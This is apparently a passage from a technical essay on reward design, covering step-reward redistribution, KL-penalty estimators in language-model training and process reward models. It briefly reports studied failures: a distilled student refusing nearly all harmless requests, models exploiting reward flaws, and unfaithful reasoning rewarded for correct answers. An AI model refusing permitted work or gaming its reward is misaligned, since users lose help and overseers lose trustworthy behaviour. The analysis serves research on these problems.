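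The designer could also restore an ordinary reward by testing the agent's ability to return to the start. A recall signal could come on at random moments, with a penalty if the agent isn't back within 50 steps. The reward then depends only on what happens in the run, including whether the signal is on. An agent that locks itself in loses reward whenever the signal comes on. However, the test measures whether the agent does return, so an agent that hasn't yet learned the way back is penalised even when the door is open.

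## Learning step rewards from a score for the whole sequence

Suppose the machine's owner keeps no changeover table and gives the agent only one total at the end of each run. In practice, for example, a chemist who builds a molecule step by step may be able to test it only when it is complete.

An agent can learn from the total alone, but slowly. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that methods that update each value from the one after it need exponentially more updates as the delay grows. Averaging the totals of complete runs avoids this problem, but the averages are noisy because each total also reflects every other choice in the run. The alternative is to work out a reward for each step from the totals and train the agent on those rewards.

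### Fitting step rewards to the totals

Least-squares return decomposition looks for a reward r̂(s,a) whose sum over each run is as close as possible to the observed total. It minimises

average over runs τ of [ R(τ) − Σₜ r̂(sₜ,aₜ) ]²,

where R(τ) is the total for the run τ. The method assumes that some reward on single state-action pairs adds up to roughly the right total. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, give examples where this is reasonable, such as the distance a robot covers or the number of products a plant makes. Changeover costs also qualify if the state includes the previous setting.

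The totals don't always determine the step rewards. If every run of the machine starts and ends in A, the original changeover table and the flat fee of 2 per change produce the same bills, so we can't tell from the bills which one was used. This ambiguity is harmless, because both lead to the same best schedule for such runs.

A shortage of data is more serious. A hundred runs of 1,000 steps give only 100 totals from which to learn up to 100,000 step rewards. A flexible network could fit every total by assigning all of it to one recognisable step in the run, which would tell the agent very little. Ren and colleagues therefore call the task of learning step rewards from totals ill-posed.

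### Two choices that have to match

More data doesn't help if the score isn't a sum of per-step rewards. Suppose an agent makes two choices, x and y, each 0 or 1, and scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If all four sequences are equally common in the data, the average score is 0.5 whatever the first choice is, and likewise for the second. The best sum f(x) + g(y) therefore predicts 0.5 for every sequence. Its average squared error is 0.25, the same as the variance of the scores, so it explains none of the variation. Both options earn the same reward at each step, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

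A term on the pair fits exactly, with h(x,y) = 1 if x = y and 0 otherwise. If an irrelevant step w comes between the two choices, the available terms are f(x,w) and g(w,y), and neither contains both x and y. With w fixed, the gain from changing x still depends on y, so the score fails the swap test. If all combinations are equally common, the best sum over adjacent pairs is 0.5 again. Storing the first choice in the state solves the problem and takes one bit.

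The failure is less complete if the data are unbalanced. Suppose the agent already picks 1 in 80% of cases at each step, independently. The average score is then 0.8 after a first choice of 1 and 0.2 after a first choice of 0, so the best sum gives 1 a reward 0.6 higher than 0 at both steps. An agent trained on it will settle on 1,1 and score perfectly. But if 0,0 is worth 2, the averages are 0.8 and 0.4, so the best sum still gives 1 the higher reward and the agent settles on the worse match. A term on the pair would have given both matches their true scores.

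### Paying out the change in a prediction

Arjona-Medina and colleagues take a different route. Their method, RUDDER, trains a network to predict the final score from everything that has happened so far. If gₜ is the prediction after step t, the reward for that step is

gₜ − gₜ₋₁,

with the prediction before the first step set to 0. These rewards are undiscounted potential differences in which the potential depends on the whole history, so they add up to the last prediction. An extra payment at the end, equal to the true score minus the last prediction, makes the total exact. None of this depends on the form of the score. It works for matching choices, for the machine's service fee and for the most expensive changeover in a run.

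In the matching example with the 80% agent, an accurate network predicts 0.68 before the first choice. Leaving out that opening 0.68, which every run receives, the rewards are:

| First choice | Second choice | Reward for first | Reward for second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.48 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.48 | 0.80 | 1 |

After either first choice, the reward for the second averages zero under the agent's current policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal when expected future rewards are always zero. The agent can then judge an action by averaging the reward that immediately follows it. They prove that in an optimal redistribution, the expected reward at each step must equal the difference between two consecutive action values, q(sₜ,aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁), which is a pair term. This requires the state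 to already contain whatever determines the final score.

The paper's example is a business that repairs and sells watches. It pays for delivery long after deciding to repair a watch, and bad weather randomly raises that cost. A network that has learned the usual delivery cost for each brand subtracts that cost from the reward at the moment of the decision. It subtracts the extra cost of bad weather only when the weather turns bad, so an unrelated storm doesn't lower the reward for the decision to repair.

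The drawback of this generality is that the rewards depend on the history. In the table, choosing 1 at the second step earns 0.20 or −0.20 depending on the first choice. An agent that can't see its first choice will experience this difference as noise, as it would with a changeover cost. The rewards also depend on the policy that produced the data, so the network has to keep learning as the agent improves. For an agent that chooses at random, the first choice would earn 0 and the second 0.5 or −0.5.

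Errors in the network's predictions also become errors in the rewards. If the prediction wrongly rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then returns to 0.5, one step receives an undeserved reward of 0.2 and the next receives −0.2. The two cancel for an agent that adds up all later rewards. An optimal redistribution is attractive because it lets an agent look only at the immediate reward, but such an agent will favour the first action here. Arjona-Medina and colleagues list these spurious rewards among the method's limitations. They use an LSTM, a network with a memory that can stay unchanged between important events, partly because its consecutive predictions tend to share errors.

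The extra reward at the end is needed to correct any error in the last prediction. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) restates RUDDER with step rewards that add up to the predicted score, which only approximates the true one. In the matching example, a network that always predicted 0.5 would then give every run a total reward of 0.5. With the extra reward at the end, the agent would instead get its original delayed reward, which is slow to learn from but still correct.

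A network can also predict the score well but assign credit badly. If a robot's display shows how many cans it has collected, the network can predict the score from the final display alone and give no credit to the steps that put the cans there. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away", and they counter it by feeding the network the changes between consecutive steps. The version in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* also trains the network on its prediction errors at every step, not just the last.

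RUDDER was much faster than the alternatives on three small tasks that its inventors designed to expose those alternatives' weaknesses. On 52 Atari games, it learned faster than a PPO baseline in 32 and slower in 20. It finished with the higher score in 29, but a split of 29 to 23 could easily be due to chance. The gains were larger in four games that the researchers picked for their delayed rewards, where one would expect the method to help.

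### Random subsets and divided runs

Ren and colleagues return to the least-squares sum and make it cheaper. Computing the sum for a run of 1,000 steps means evaluating the network 1,000 times, so their method, randomized return decomposition, draws K steps at random and multiplies their sum by T/K, where T is the length of the run. The estimate is right on average, but its randomness adds a penalty to the loss:

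T² × (variance of r̂ within the run) × (1/K)(1 − (K−1)/(T−1)).

The product of the last two factors is 1 for K = 1, about 0.015 for K = 64 and T = 1,000, and 0 when K = T. The penalty pushes the rewards within a run towards each other. When K = 1 and all runs have the same length, the reward for each state-action pair is the average of R/T over the runs that contain it.

The method still assumes that the score is a sum, so for the matching choices it gives both options the same reward. It helps with the shortage of data because it favors smooth rewards among the many that fit the totals. In tests on simulated robots with K = 64 and 30 training runs per task, it generally beat RUDDER and a method that spreads each total evenly, and it beat a version of itself without the penalty on most tasks.

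Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, allow more general scores. They cut each run at a random point and train a network so that its scores for the two parts add up to the run's total reward. A cut at the start leaves the whole run as one part. The score for a part can be any function of its steps, so it can account for interactions between them. The reward for a step is the score of the run through that step minus the score of the run before it.

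With the matching choices, the network can learn the true score for the whole run and 0.25 for each single choice. The first choice then earns 0.25, and the second earns 0.75 if it matches and −0.25 if it doesn't, so the rewards add up to the true score. But Lin and colleagues train a second network to predict these differences from the current state and action alone. If the state doesn't include the first choice, the second network can only learn the average of 0.75 and −0.25, so every choice earns 0.25 and the rewards again don't depend on whether the choices match.

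Lin and colleagues took this last step because agents that received the history-dependent differences directly did worse on all four tasks used for this comparison. The full method learned faster than RUDDER on all seven of their simulated robot tasks, with five runs each, and faster than randomized return decomposition on most of them.

Lin and colleagues also varied the number of cuts. Agents did best with one or five cuts, and poorly with no cuts or with a cut at every step, which amounts to the ordinary sum over steps. The scores contained no interactions, because the researchers took tasks with ordinary step rewards, hid those rewards and revealed only their sum at the end. A sum over steps was therefore the correct form, and longer parts must have helped by making it easier to learn. Ren and colleagues built their tests in the same way, so neither set of experiments shows how well the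 methods work when the score is not a sum.

### Correlated rewards

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, object that earlier methods treat the rewards at different steps as independent, and point out that consecutive rewards in several robot tasks are correlated. This is true, but correlated rewards can still add up. A robot that is fast now will probably be fast a moment later, but the total distance it covers is still exactly the sum of the distances covered at each step. In the matching example, adding up the rewards fails because the value of one choice depends on the other, not because the rewards are correlated.

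Their method models the unknown reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs have similar outputs. A kernel function sets how similar the rewards for two state-action pairs should be. For each step i, the method subtracts the estimated rewards of all the other steps from the total and treats the remainder as a noisy observation of the reward at i. *Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025) had used the same leave-one-out idea with a separate probability distribution for each step's reward.

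The leave-one-out targets contain less information than they seem to. The gap between the target for step i and the current estimate for step i is

R − (sum of the other estimates) − (estimate for i) = R − (sum of all estimates),

which is the same number e for every step. The part of the loss that measures fit is therefore e² times a weight that depends on how similar the steps in the run are. For two steps whose rewards have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and with no noise, e² has the weight 1/(1 + ρ). The weight is 1 if the steps are unrelated and about 0.53 if ρ = 0.9. The kernel thus changes how much each run counts and how the correction for its error spreads over its steps. With an identity matrix in place of the kernel and no noise, the method reduces to ordinary least squares, as Xiao and Yu prove.

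The agent still receives a reward that depends on only one state and one action. For the matching choices, a different weighting could move the constant prediction away from 0.5, but it could not make one option score higher than the other.

Xiao and Yu tested the method on four simulated robots, again with hidden step rewards. They updated the reward model every 100 steps with four complete runs, and trained each agent five times. In their learning curves, the method does better than randomized return decomposition, even spreading and learning from the plain total on all four robots, most clearly on HalfCheetah. The comparison leaves out the method of Lin and colleagues and covers only robots for which Xiao and Yu considered the correlations suitable. The best kernel varied, and the smoothest, which they used in the main comparison, was the worst of three on Walker2d. Each update takes time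 proportional to the cube of the run's length, so doubling the length makes an update take eight times as long.

### Redistribution in language-model training

RUDDER's main drawback, that its rewards depend on the history, largely disappears in language models. When a language model writes an answer, its state is the question and everything it has written so far, so a reward that depends on that history is an ordinary reward on states and actions.

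*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective* (2026) redistributes the outcome reward of a conversation over its turns. Each turn receives the change in a potential, which is set to zero at the start and the end, so the last turn receives the outcome reward minus the credit already given to earlier turns. The total therefore equals the outcome reward even if the potential is poor. RUDDER's correction at the end of a sequence gives the same protection.

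Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before an answer, and often only the answer is scored. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several responses to the same question and gives every token in a response the same credit. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) divides the chain into segments and credits each separately. At each segment boundary, it measures the probabilities the model assigns to the correct answer and to a reference solution. A segment's raw credit is the combined increase in these two probabilities. The model only has to evaluate existing text, which takes much less compute than writing many continuations from every boundary and counting how many succeed. The latter took 100 GPU-hours for 30 questions.

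They trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B Instruct, and measured its accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems:

| | AIME24 | AIME25 | AIME26 | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.692 | 0.429 | 0.267 | 0.906 | 0.781 |
| GRPO | 0.850 | 0.600 | 0.442 | 0.915 | 0.804 |
| RREDCoT | 0.908 | 0.583 | 0.475 | 0.935 | 0.823 |

Redistribution did better on four of the five sets, but the margins are small. The model attempted each of the 30 AIME24 questions eight times, and redistribution's lead was about 14 correct answers out of 240 attempts. The table doesn't show variation between training runs. Training with redistribution also took 1.5 to 2 times as much compute and used reference solutions that GRPO doesn't need, so some of the gain may come from the extra information rather than better credit assignment. In a smaller test, Ielanskyi and colleagues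 replaced the reference solutions with the model's own answers, and the method beat published GRPO-trained models on three of five sets.

This method is also less certain than RUDDER to preserve the exact total. Ielanskyi and colleagues require the shares to add up to 1, so that redistribution leaves the credit for the whole response unchanged. But in the main experiment, they divided the raw credits by the sum of their absolute values, so the shares add up to 1 only if no segment has negative credit. If the raw credits are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, the shares are 0.33, −0.11 and 0.56, which add up to 0.78. Each token also receives only its own segment's share. Leaving out the later segments' shares is sound if they average zero, as in an optimal redistribution, but an approximate redistribution doesn't guarantee that.

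Relying on a reference solution limits where the method applies. If a problem has several different solutions, a chain heading for a different correct one may make the reference solution less probable, and so lose credit for good steps. Ielanskyi and colleagues expect this to be rare in mathematics, where they assume that correct solutions are mostly similar. They say the reference solution may give little guidance for constraint satisfaction problems.

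## The KL penalty in language-model training

Reinforcement learning can damage a language model while raising its reward. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, list three common problems: the model's language drifts, it exploits flaws in the reward, and it forgets skills it had before. Designers therefore often penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, which is usually a copy from before training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives response y to a prompt, and π₀(y) is the probability under the reference model, the divergence is

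KL(π‖π₀) = average of log [π(y)/π₀(y)] over responses y from the trained model.

Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β is a weight. This penalty depends on the agent's own policy, unlike the machine's changeover table, so the penalty for the same response can change during training.

### An exact sum over tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and its probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

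log [π(y)/π₀(y)] = Σₜ log [π(yₜ|sₜ)/π₀(yₜ|sₜ)].

Here the state sₜ is the prompt and all the text before token t. Adding the token yₜ to sₜ gives sₜ₊₁, so each term is a cost on two consecutive states. Each term generally depends on more than two consecutive tokens, because the probability of a token can depend on a word thousands of tokens earlier.

Suppose the trained model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.8. The token log-ratios are log 2 ≈ 0.693 and log 0.5 ≈ −0.693, which add up to 0. Both models give the two-token sequence a probability of 0.2, so its log-ratio is also 0. Without discounting, the token log-ratios add up to the sequence log-ratio for every response. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the token terms in this example would add up to 0.069 instead.

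These terms are undiscounted differences in a potential, the log-ratio of the text so far. They still affect behaviour because the potential at the end of a response equals the whole penalty rather than zero.

By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between whole responses is also a sum over tokens. It equals the expected sum of the divergences between next-token distributions, at prefixes generated by the trained model (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*).

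### Two estimates with the same average

Nobody can add up the divergence over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from samples. Two estimates are common, and John Schulman popularised the less obvious one. With w = π₀/π for the sampled token, they are

K1 = −log w

K3 = w − 1 − log w.

K1 is the log-ratio, log(π/π₀). K3 adds w − 1, where w = π₀/π. The added term averages zero over tokens sampled from the model because the average of w is the sum of π₀ over all tokens, which is 1. Suppose the model gives two tokens equal probability, while the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.75. K1 is then 0.693 for the first token and −0.405 for the second, while K3 is 0.193 and 0.095. Both average 0.144, which is the true divergence. K3 is never negative and usually varies less than K1, and *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives these as its advantages in GRPO.

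But K3, unlike K1, does not generally add up over tokens to its value for the whole sequence. In the example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the ratios w are 0.5 and 2, so K3 is 0.193 for the first token and 0.307 for the second, a total of 0.5. For the whole sequence, w is 1 and K3 is 0. Both calculations are right on average over many responses, but they can give different values for a single response. Switching from token ratios to a sequence ratio can therefore change the penalty on individual responses with K3, but not with K1.

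### Charging a token for what comes later

Even an exact sum can train a model in two different ways. Making a token more likely changes the divergence at that token, and it also changes what the model goes on to write, and so the divergence later. Write ℓₜ for the log-ratio of token t and ∇log π(yₜ|sₜ) for the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make that token more likely. The gradient of the sequence-level divergence is the average of

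Σₜ (ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓ_T) ∇log π(yₜ|sₜ).

Log-ratios from before token t drop out because the token can't affect them. Many training programs use a token-level gradient instead:

Σₜ ℓₜ ∇log π(yₜ|sₜ).

Tang and Munos point out that this is only part of the full gradient. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026), the sequence-level gradient penalises each token for the divergence of all later tokens, while the token-level gradient penalises it only for its own divergence. The token-level version resembles the machine that changed to B because the change cost only 1, ignoring the cost of 3 it would incur to leave.

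The two gradients can lead to different policies when there is a reward. Without one, both are zero once the model matches the reference. Suppose the reference starts with A or B equally often. After A, the response ends with no reward. After B, the reference continues with C or D equally often, and C gets a reward of 2. With β = 1, both gradients lead the model to choose C after B 88% of the time, which adds an average divergence of 0.33. The sequence-level gradient includes this divergence in the penalty for choosing B, and the model settles on B 81% of the time. The token-level gradient leaves it out, and the model settles on B 85% of the time.

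The argument for ignoring later divergence is that it reduces noise in the gradient estimate. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares worst-case bounds on the variance when log-ratios and gradients are bounded. For a response of T tokens, the sequence-level estimate multiplies each token's gradient by a sum of up to T log-ratios, so its size can grow with T² and its variance with T⁴. The token-level estimate uses only one log-ratio per token, which limits the growth of its variance to T². The actual variance may grow more slowly than these bounds, since errors in different tokens can cancel.

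Fu and colleagues also multiply later log-ratios by powers of a discount factor γ, so that γ = 0 gives the token-level gradient and γ = 1 the sequence-level one. In their toy experiment, a higher γ generally made the gradient noisier, and with γ = 1 the policy drifted instead of moving steadily to its target. Discounting can therefore reduce noise, but *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that it also changes the objective, unlike subtracting a baseline, which leaves the average gradient unchanged.

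### In the reward or in the loss

As with smoothness penalties for robots, a designer can put the KL estimate in the reward or in the training loss. If the estimate is in the reward, the training program treats it as a fixed number and makes responses with a high estimate less likely. If it is in the loss, the program holds the sampled text fixed and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the estimate. The full gradient is generally the sum of the gradients from these two methods, because changing the model changes both the estimate for each response and how often each response occurs.

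With K1, the reward part is already the full sequence-level gradient. The loss part averages zero, because

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

K1 in the loss therefore adds noise without pulling the model towards the reference at all.

With K3 in the loss, the average gradient at each token is that of the forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), rather than the reverse KL, KL(π‖π₀). Forward KL also pulls the model towards the reference, but Tang and Munos call this effect incidental. It comes entirely from the term w − 1, which is there only to reduce noise. The pull would double if that term were doubled and disappear if it were removed, although the estimate would have the right average in each case.

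Using K3 in the reward is worse, because its average gradient is the correct one minus the gradient of the forward KL. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.1 where the reference gives it 0.5. The K1 penalty is −1.61 for the first token and 0.59 for the second, so training makes the first more likely, as it should. The K3 penalty is 2.39 for the first and 0.14 for the second, so training makes the first even less likely. The K3 penalty on the first token then grows as the model moves further from the reference.

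### Testing the four combinations

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics questions from the MATH dataset, with a reward for a correct final answer. They tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and always sampled responses from the current model.

| Estimate and place | Average gradient, compared with the sequence-level KL | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | Correct | Stable |
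| K1 in loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in loss | Biased (token-level forward KL) | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β except 0.1. The paper's text describes Qwen's training as stable at β = 0.1, but a caption describes it as unstable. Shah and colleagues suggest that the zero-average term destabilised training by adding variance.

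They then compared the two stable combinations on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were unlike the training data. K1 in the reward did better on all of them. With β = 0.05, its average relative gains over K3 in the loss were:

| Model | Mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

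A further test on Qwen with β = 0.1 used the same estimate in both the reward and the loss, which makes the average gradient correct for both K1 and K3. Both versions did better than using K3 in the loss alone. Using K1 in the reward alone was still best on mathematics, while using K3 in both places was best on the science questions.

Shah and colleagues conclude that designers should use unbiased gradients by default. The results fit that advice, but two penalties with the same β may not be equally strong. The same is true of the smoothness penalties to which Ahmed and colleagues gave equal weights. Scores rose as β fell, and training without any KL penalty did best in a separate experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code. K1 in the reward could therefore have scored higher partly because it constrained the model less.

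Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting training reward against the model's actual divergence from the reference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH questions and found that using K3 in the loss gave about the same reward as the correct gradient at the same divergence. They suggest that the forward and reverse KL nearly agree when the model stays close to the reference. They did not test on unfamiliar subjects, so the gains on the science questions could still be a real effect of the gradient.

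Bias also does not predict which runs are stable when the samples are out of date. Large training systems often save time by training on responses from an older copy of the model, and none of the four combinations then has a correct gradient. Shah and colleagues tested this on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and on MATH. Training was again stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss, but not with the other two combinations or without a KL penalty. In these runs, the penalty was useful for keeping training stable, even if preserving the model's old skills was not a goal.

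### The case for K3 in the loss

Using the K3 estimator as a loss term gives the wrong gradient for the reverse KL, at both the token and sequence level. But it is a reasonable way to minimise the token-level forward KL, which some designers may prefer. The forward KL strongly penalises the model for giving very low probability to tokens that the reference model often uses, and the token-level gradient avoids the noise from later tokens' log-ratios.

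Zhang and Ba argue for token-level penalties in the loss when responses are long and rewards are reliable. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine and averaged its accuracy over seven question sets. GRPO, with K3 in the loss, scored 31.2%, while WARP, an earlier method with a sequence-level penalty, scored 10.6%. They cite this gap as support for token-level penalties, but the experiment compares whole methods, so the gap may have other causes.

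Their other results say more about K3. In these runs, the reference was a moving average of the model's own recent parameters:

| Token-level penalty | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| K3 from the sampled token | 34.8% |
| Forward KL, exact for the 32 likeliest tokens | 42.3% |
| Reverse KL, exact for the 32 likeliest tokens | 36.4% |

Calculating the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens, and sampling only from the rest, gives the same average gradient as using K3 in the loss but with less noise. This raised accuracy by 7.5 points. Switching from forward to reverse KL then lost most of the gain, although reverse KL is the divergence K3 is meant to estimate. Reverse KL caught up with forward KL, at 42.5%, when Zhang and Ba added a term that moves probability away from the most likely tokens. On this task, the noise in K3 seems to have been a bigger problem than its bias.

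The noise is greatest for tokens that are much less likely under the model than under the reference. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5, then w = 500. The model rarely samples this token, but when it does, K3 in the loss multiplies its gradient by 500, whereas the token-level reverse KL would multiply it by about 6. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also identifies such tokens as the worst case for K3.

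The report corrects this by multiplying K3 by the ratio of the current model's probability to that of the model that wrote the response. When the two models are the same, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays the same, but its gradient changes because the program also differentiates the ratio. This adds the part of the gradient that is missing when K3 is only in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead keeps the value of K3 but uses the gradient of half the squared log-ratio, and that gradient is ℓₜ∇log π(yₜ|sₜ).

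Zhang and Ba describe a similar correction as unbiased, meaning that it gives the right gradient for the token-level divergence. Shah and colleagues use "unbiased" to refer to the sequence-level divergence. Even a corrected K3 term in the loss doesn't penalize a token for its effect on the divergence at later tokens.

### When the model starts far from the reference

In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a large teacher model, which replaces the reference model. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses, and the teacher supplies the probabilities to compare with the student's. The divergence between them starts large, so the choice of gradient matters more.

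Tang and Munos distilled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one and tracked the sequence-level reverse KL. Using K3 in the loss reduced this divergence only slightly. The correct token-level gradient reduced it more, and the sequence-level gradient reduced it faster still, especially when its noise was lowered. The comparison favours the sequence-level gradient because that gradient directly targets the divergence being measured, and a lower divergence does not guarantee a more useful student.

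In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B and tested the models on harmless requests from a safety dataset. The teacher refused 17.5% of the requests. The student trained with the sequence-level objective refused nearly all of them, but students trained with token-level objectives did not.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call future agreement bias, in which the sequence-level gradient favours tokens after which student and teacher already agree. They prove that this gradient acts like a token-level gradient towards an altered teacher, whose probability for each token is multiplied by e⁻ᴰ, where D is the expected divergence in the rest of the response.

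Suppose the teacher refuses a given request with probability 0.175, and the student can copy a refusal perfectly but would accumulate a divergence of 6 over a 300-token helpful answer, which is only 0.02 per token. The altered teacher gives refusing a weight of 0.175 and helping a weight of 0.825 × e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.002, so the student learns to refuse about 99% of the time. The bias would disappear if the student later learned to write helpful answers as the teacher does, but a student that almost always refuses gets little practice at helping.

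The same bias makes the student learn a response from the end backwards, since the right choice of early tokens depends on how well the student matches the teacher on later ones. Strauss and colleagues prove that on a task of finding a path through a branching tree, this can make training with the sequence-level objective exponentially slower than with token-level ones. Token-level training, however, can fail to correct repetition. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a loop where the teacher also gives each repeated token a high probability, so the log-ratios hardly penalise the loop and a designer may need to add a separate repetition penalty.

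### Long attempts and short decisions

Because the KL penalty is summed over tokens, it is also larger for a long stretch of text than for a short one. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that check their own work. It divides a response into attempts at an answer, each L tokens long, and decisions to stop or try again, each treated as a single action. If each token diverges by about the same amount, the penalty is of order L for an attempt and of order 1 for a decision. With a divergence of 0.01 per token, the penalty is 3 for a 300-token attempt and 0.01 for a decision.

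The reward for a correct answer, by contrast, gives attempts and decisions the same credit. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty limits changes in how the model writes its attempts but leaves the model fairly free to change its decisions about when to stop. They suggest that this partly explains why reinforcement learning teaches models to correct themselves.

The argument is right about the immediate penalties but omits two things. First, a model may change the probabilities of its decisions much more than those of its ordinary tokens. Raising the probability of trying again from 0.01 to 0.9 adds a penalty of log 90 ≈ 4.5 each time the model tries again, which is more than the penalty for the whole 300-token attempt. Second, later penalties also affect the decision. Zhao and colleagues assume that the penalty is part of the reward, so deciding to try again also incurs the penalties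 on the next attempt. In the example, the total penalty is 0.01 for stopping and at least 3.01 for trying again. This strongly discourages further attempts, although the decision to try again is supposed to be free of penalty.

Their assumption about where the KL penalty is placed also doesn't fit GRPO, which both Shah and colleagues and Tang and Munos describe as having the K3 estimator in the loss. With the penalty there, each token is penalized only for its own divergence, so a decision to try again is not penalized for the divergence of the attempt that follows.

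Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating worked examples that included corrections. On three-digit by six-digit problems, the reinforcement-learning model got 90% right and the imitation model got 49%. As the problems got harder, the reinforcement-learning model continued to reject roughly half of its wrong answers, while the imitation model came to accept nearly all of its own. This is good evidence that the two kinds of training produce different decisions, but the experiments did not vary the KL penalty, so they can't show that it caused the difference.

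## Step scores and repetition penalties in language-model training

A language model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, gave a small reasoning model questions about news articles and had a larger model check its work against the articles. The checks found that 67% of the final answers were faithful to the article, but only 6% of the reasoning chains had no unfaithful sentences. Some of the flagged sentences were harmless asides, and counting only the sentences that mattered most to the answer raised the share of faithful chains to 39%. A reward for the final answer alone reinforces the faulty chains along with the sound ones.

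A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a reasoning chain rather than only the final answer. Some PRMs learn from people who mark each step as correct or incorrect. Others learn from sampled continuations, in which the language model finishes the solution many times from a given point and a program counts how often it succeeds. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the second approach, treating a score as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the text so far. The two kinds of score can differ, for example when a step is wrong but the model usually recovers from it. A person would mark that step incorrect, but the chance of success after it is still high.

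### What a sum assumes

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the step scores. Compare two solutions to the same problem:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | −0.5 |
| Sound | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Adding the step scores ranks the flawed solution above the sound one, and taking the minimum reverses the order. Adding assumes that good steps can make up for a wrong one. That is reasonable for a robot collecting cans, but one wrong step can invalidate a whole proof. Averaging also ranks the sound solution higher in this example, but only narrowly. With seven good steps instead of five, the flawed solution would average 0.11 and rank higher.

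The trouble comes from the positive scores, not from adding. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) adds the log-probabilities that each step is correct to get the log-probability that a solution contains no error. None of these terms can be above zero, so good steps can't offset a bad one. Five steps with probabilities of 0.95 and one with 0.1 give a solution an 8% chance of being free of errors, while two steps at 0.9 give 81%. But long solutions score low even when every step is good. A hundred steps at 0.99 give only 37%.

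### Training on the worst step

When a model writes many solutions and a PRM picks the best one, the usual rule is to pick the solution whose worst step scores highest. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that training should pursue the same goal. Their method, PURE, maximises the expected minimum of the step scores. To do this with ordinary training code, they replace each score rᵢ with

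rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

The fraction is a weight that is higher for lower scores, and the weights add up to 1. As T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its whole score and the others drop to zero, so the sum of the new scores becomes the minimum of the old ones. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1. In the flawed solution above, the wrong step then has 99.5% of the weight, and the new scores add up to −0.497. The sound solution still gets 0.1.

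They illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution from training that reached a wrong answer. The first three steps were preparation and the other six were the calculation. With summed scores, the preparation steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every calculation step received a negative credit. Training on such examples encourages the model to prepare and never calculate. With the transformed scores (and T = 1), all nine credits were negative, and the first wrong step received the lowest, −0.32.

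The transformation can also give a step the wrong credit. Suppose the first step scores 0.4 and the second could score 0.9 or 0.2. The minimum is 0.4 if the second step scores 0.9 and 0.2 if it scores 0.2, so training should favour the better step. But a step's credit includes only its own transformed score and those of later steps. With T = 0.1, the second step gets a credit of 0.006 if it scores 0.9 and 0.176 if it scores 0.2, so training favours the worse one. This happens because the second step also changes the first step's transformed score, and its credit doesn't include that change. The problem goes away when the worse step has a clearly negative score, as wrong steps often do. Rewarding each step with the change in the minimum so far would avoid the problem entirely.

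### The results of PURE

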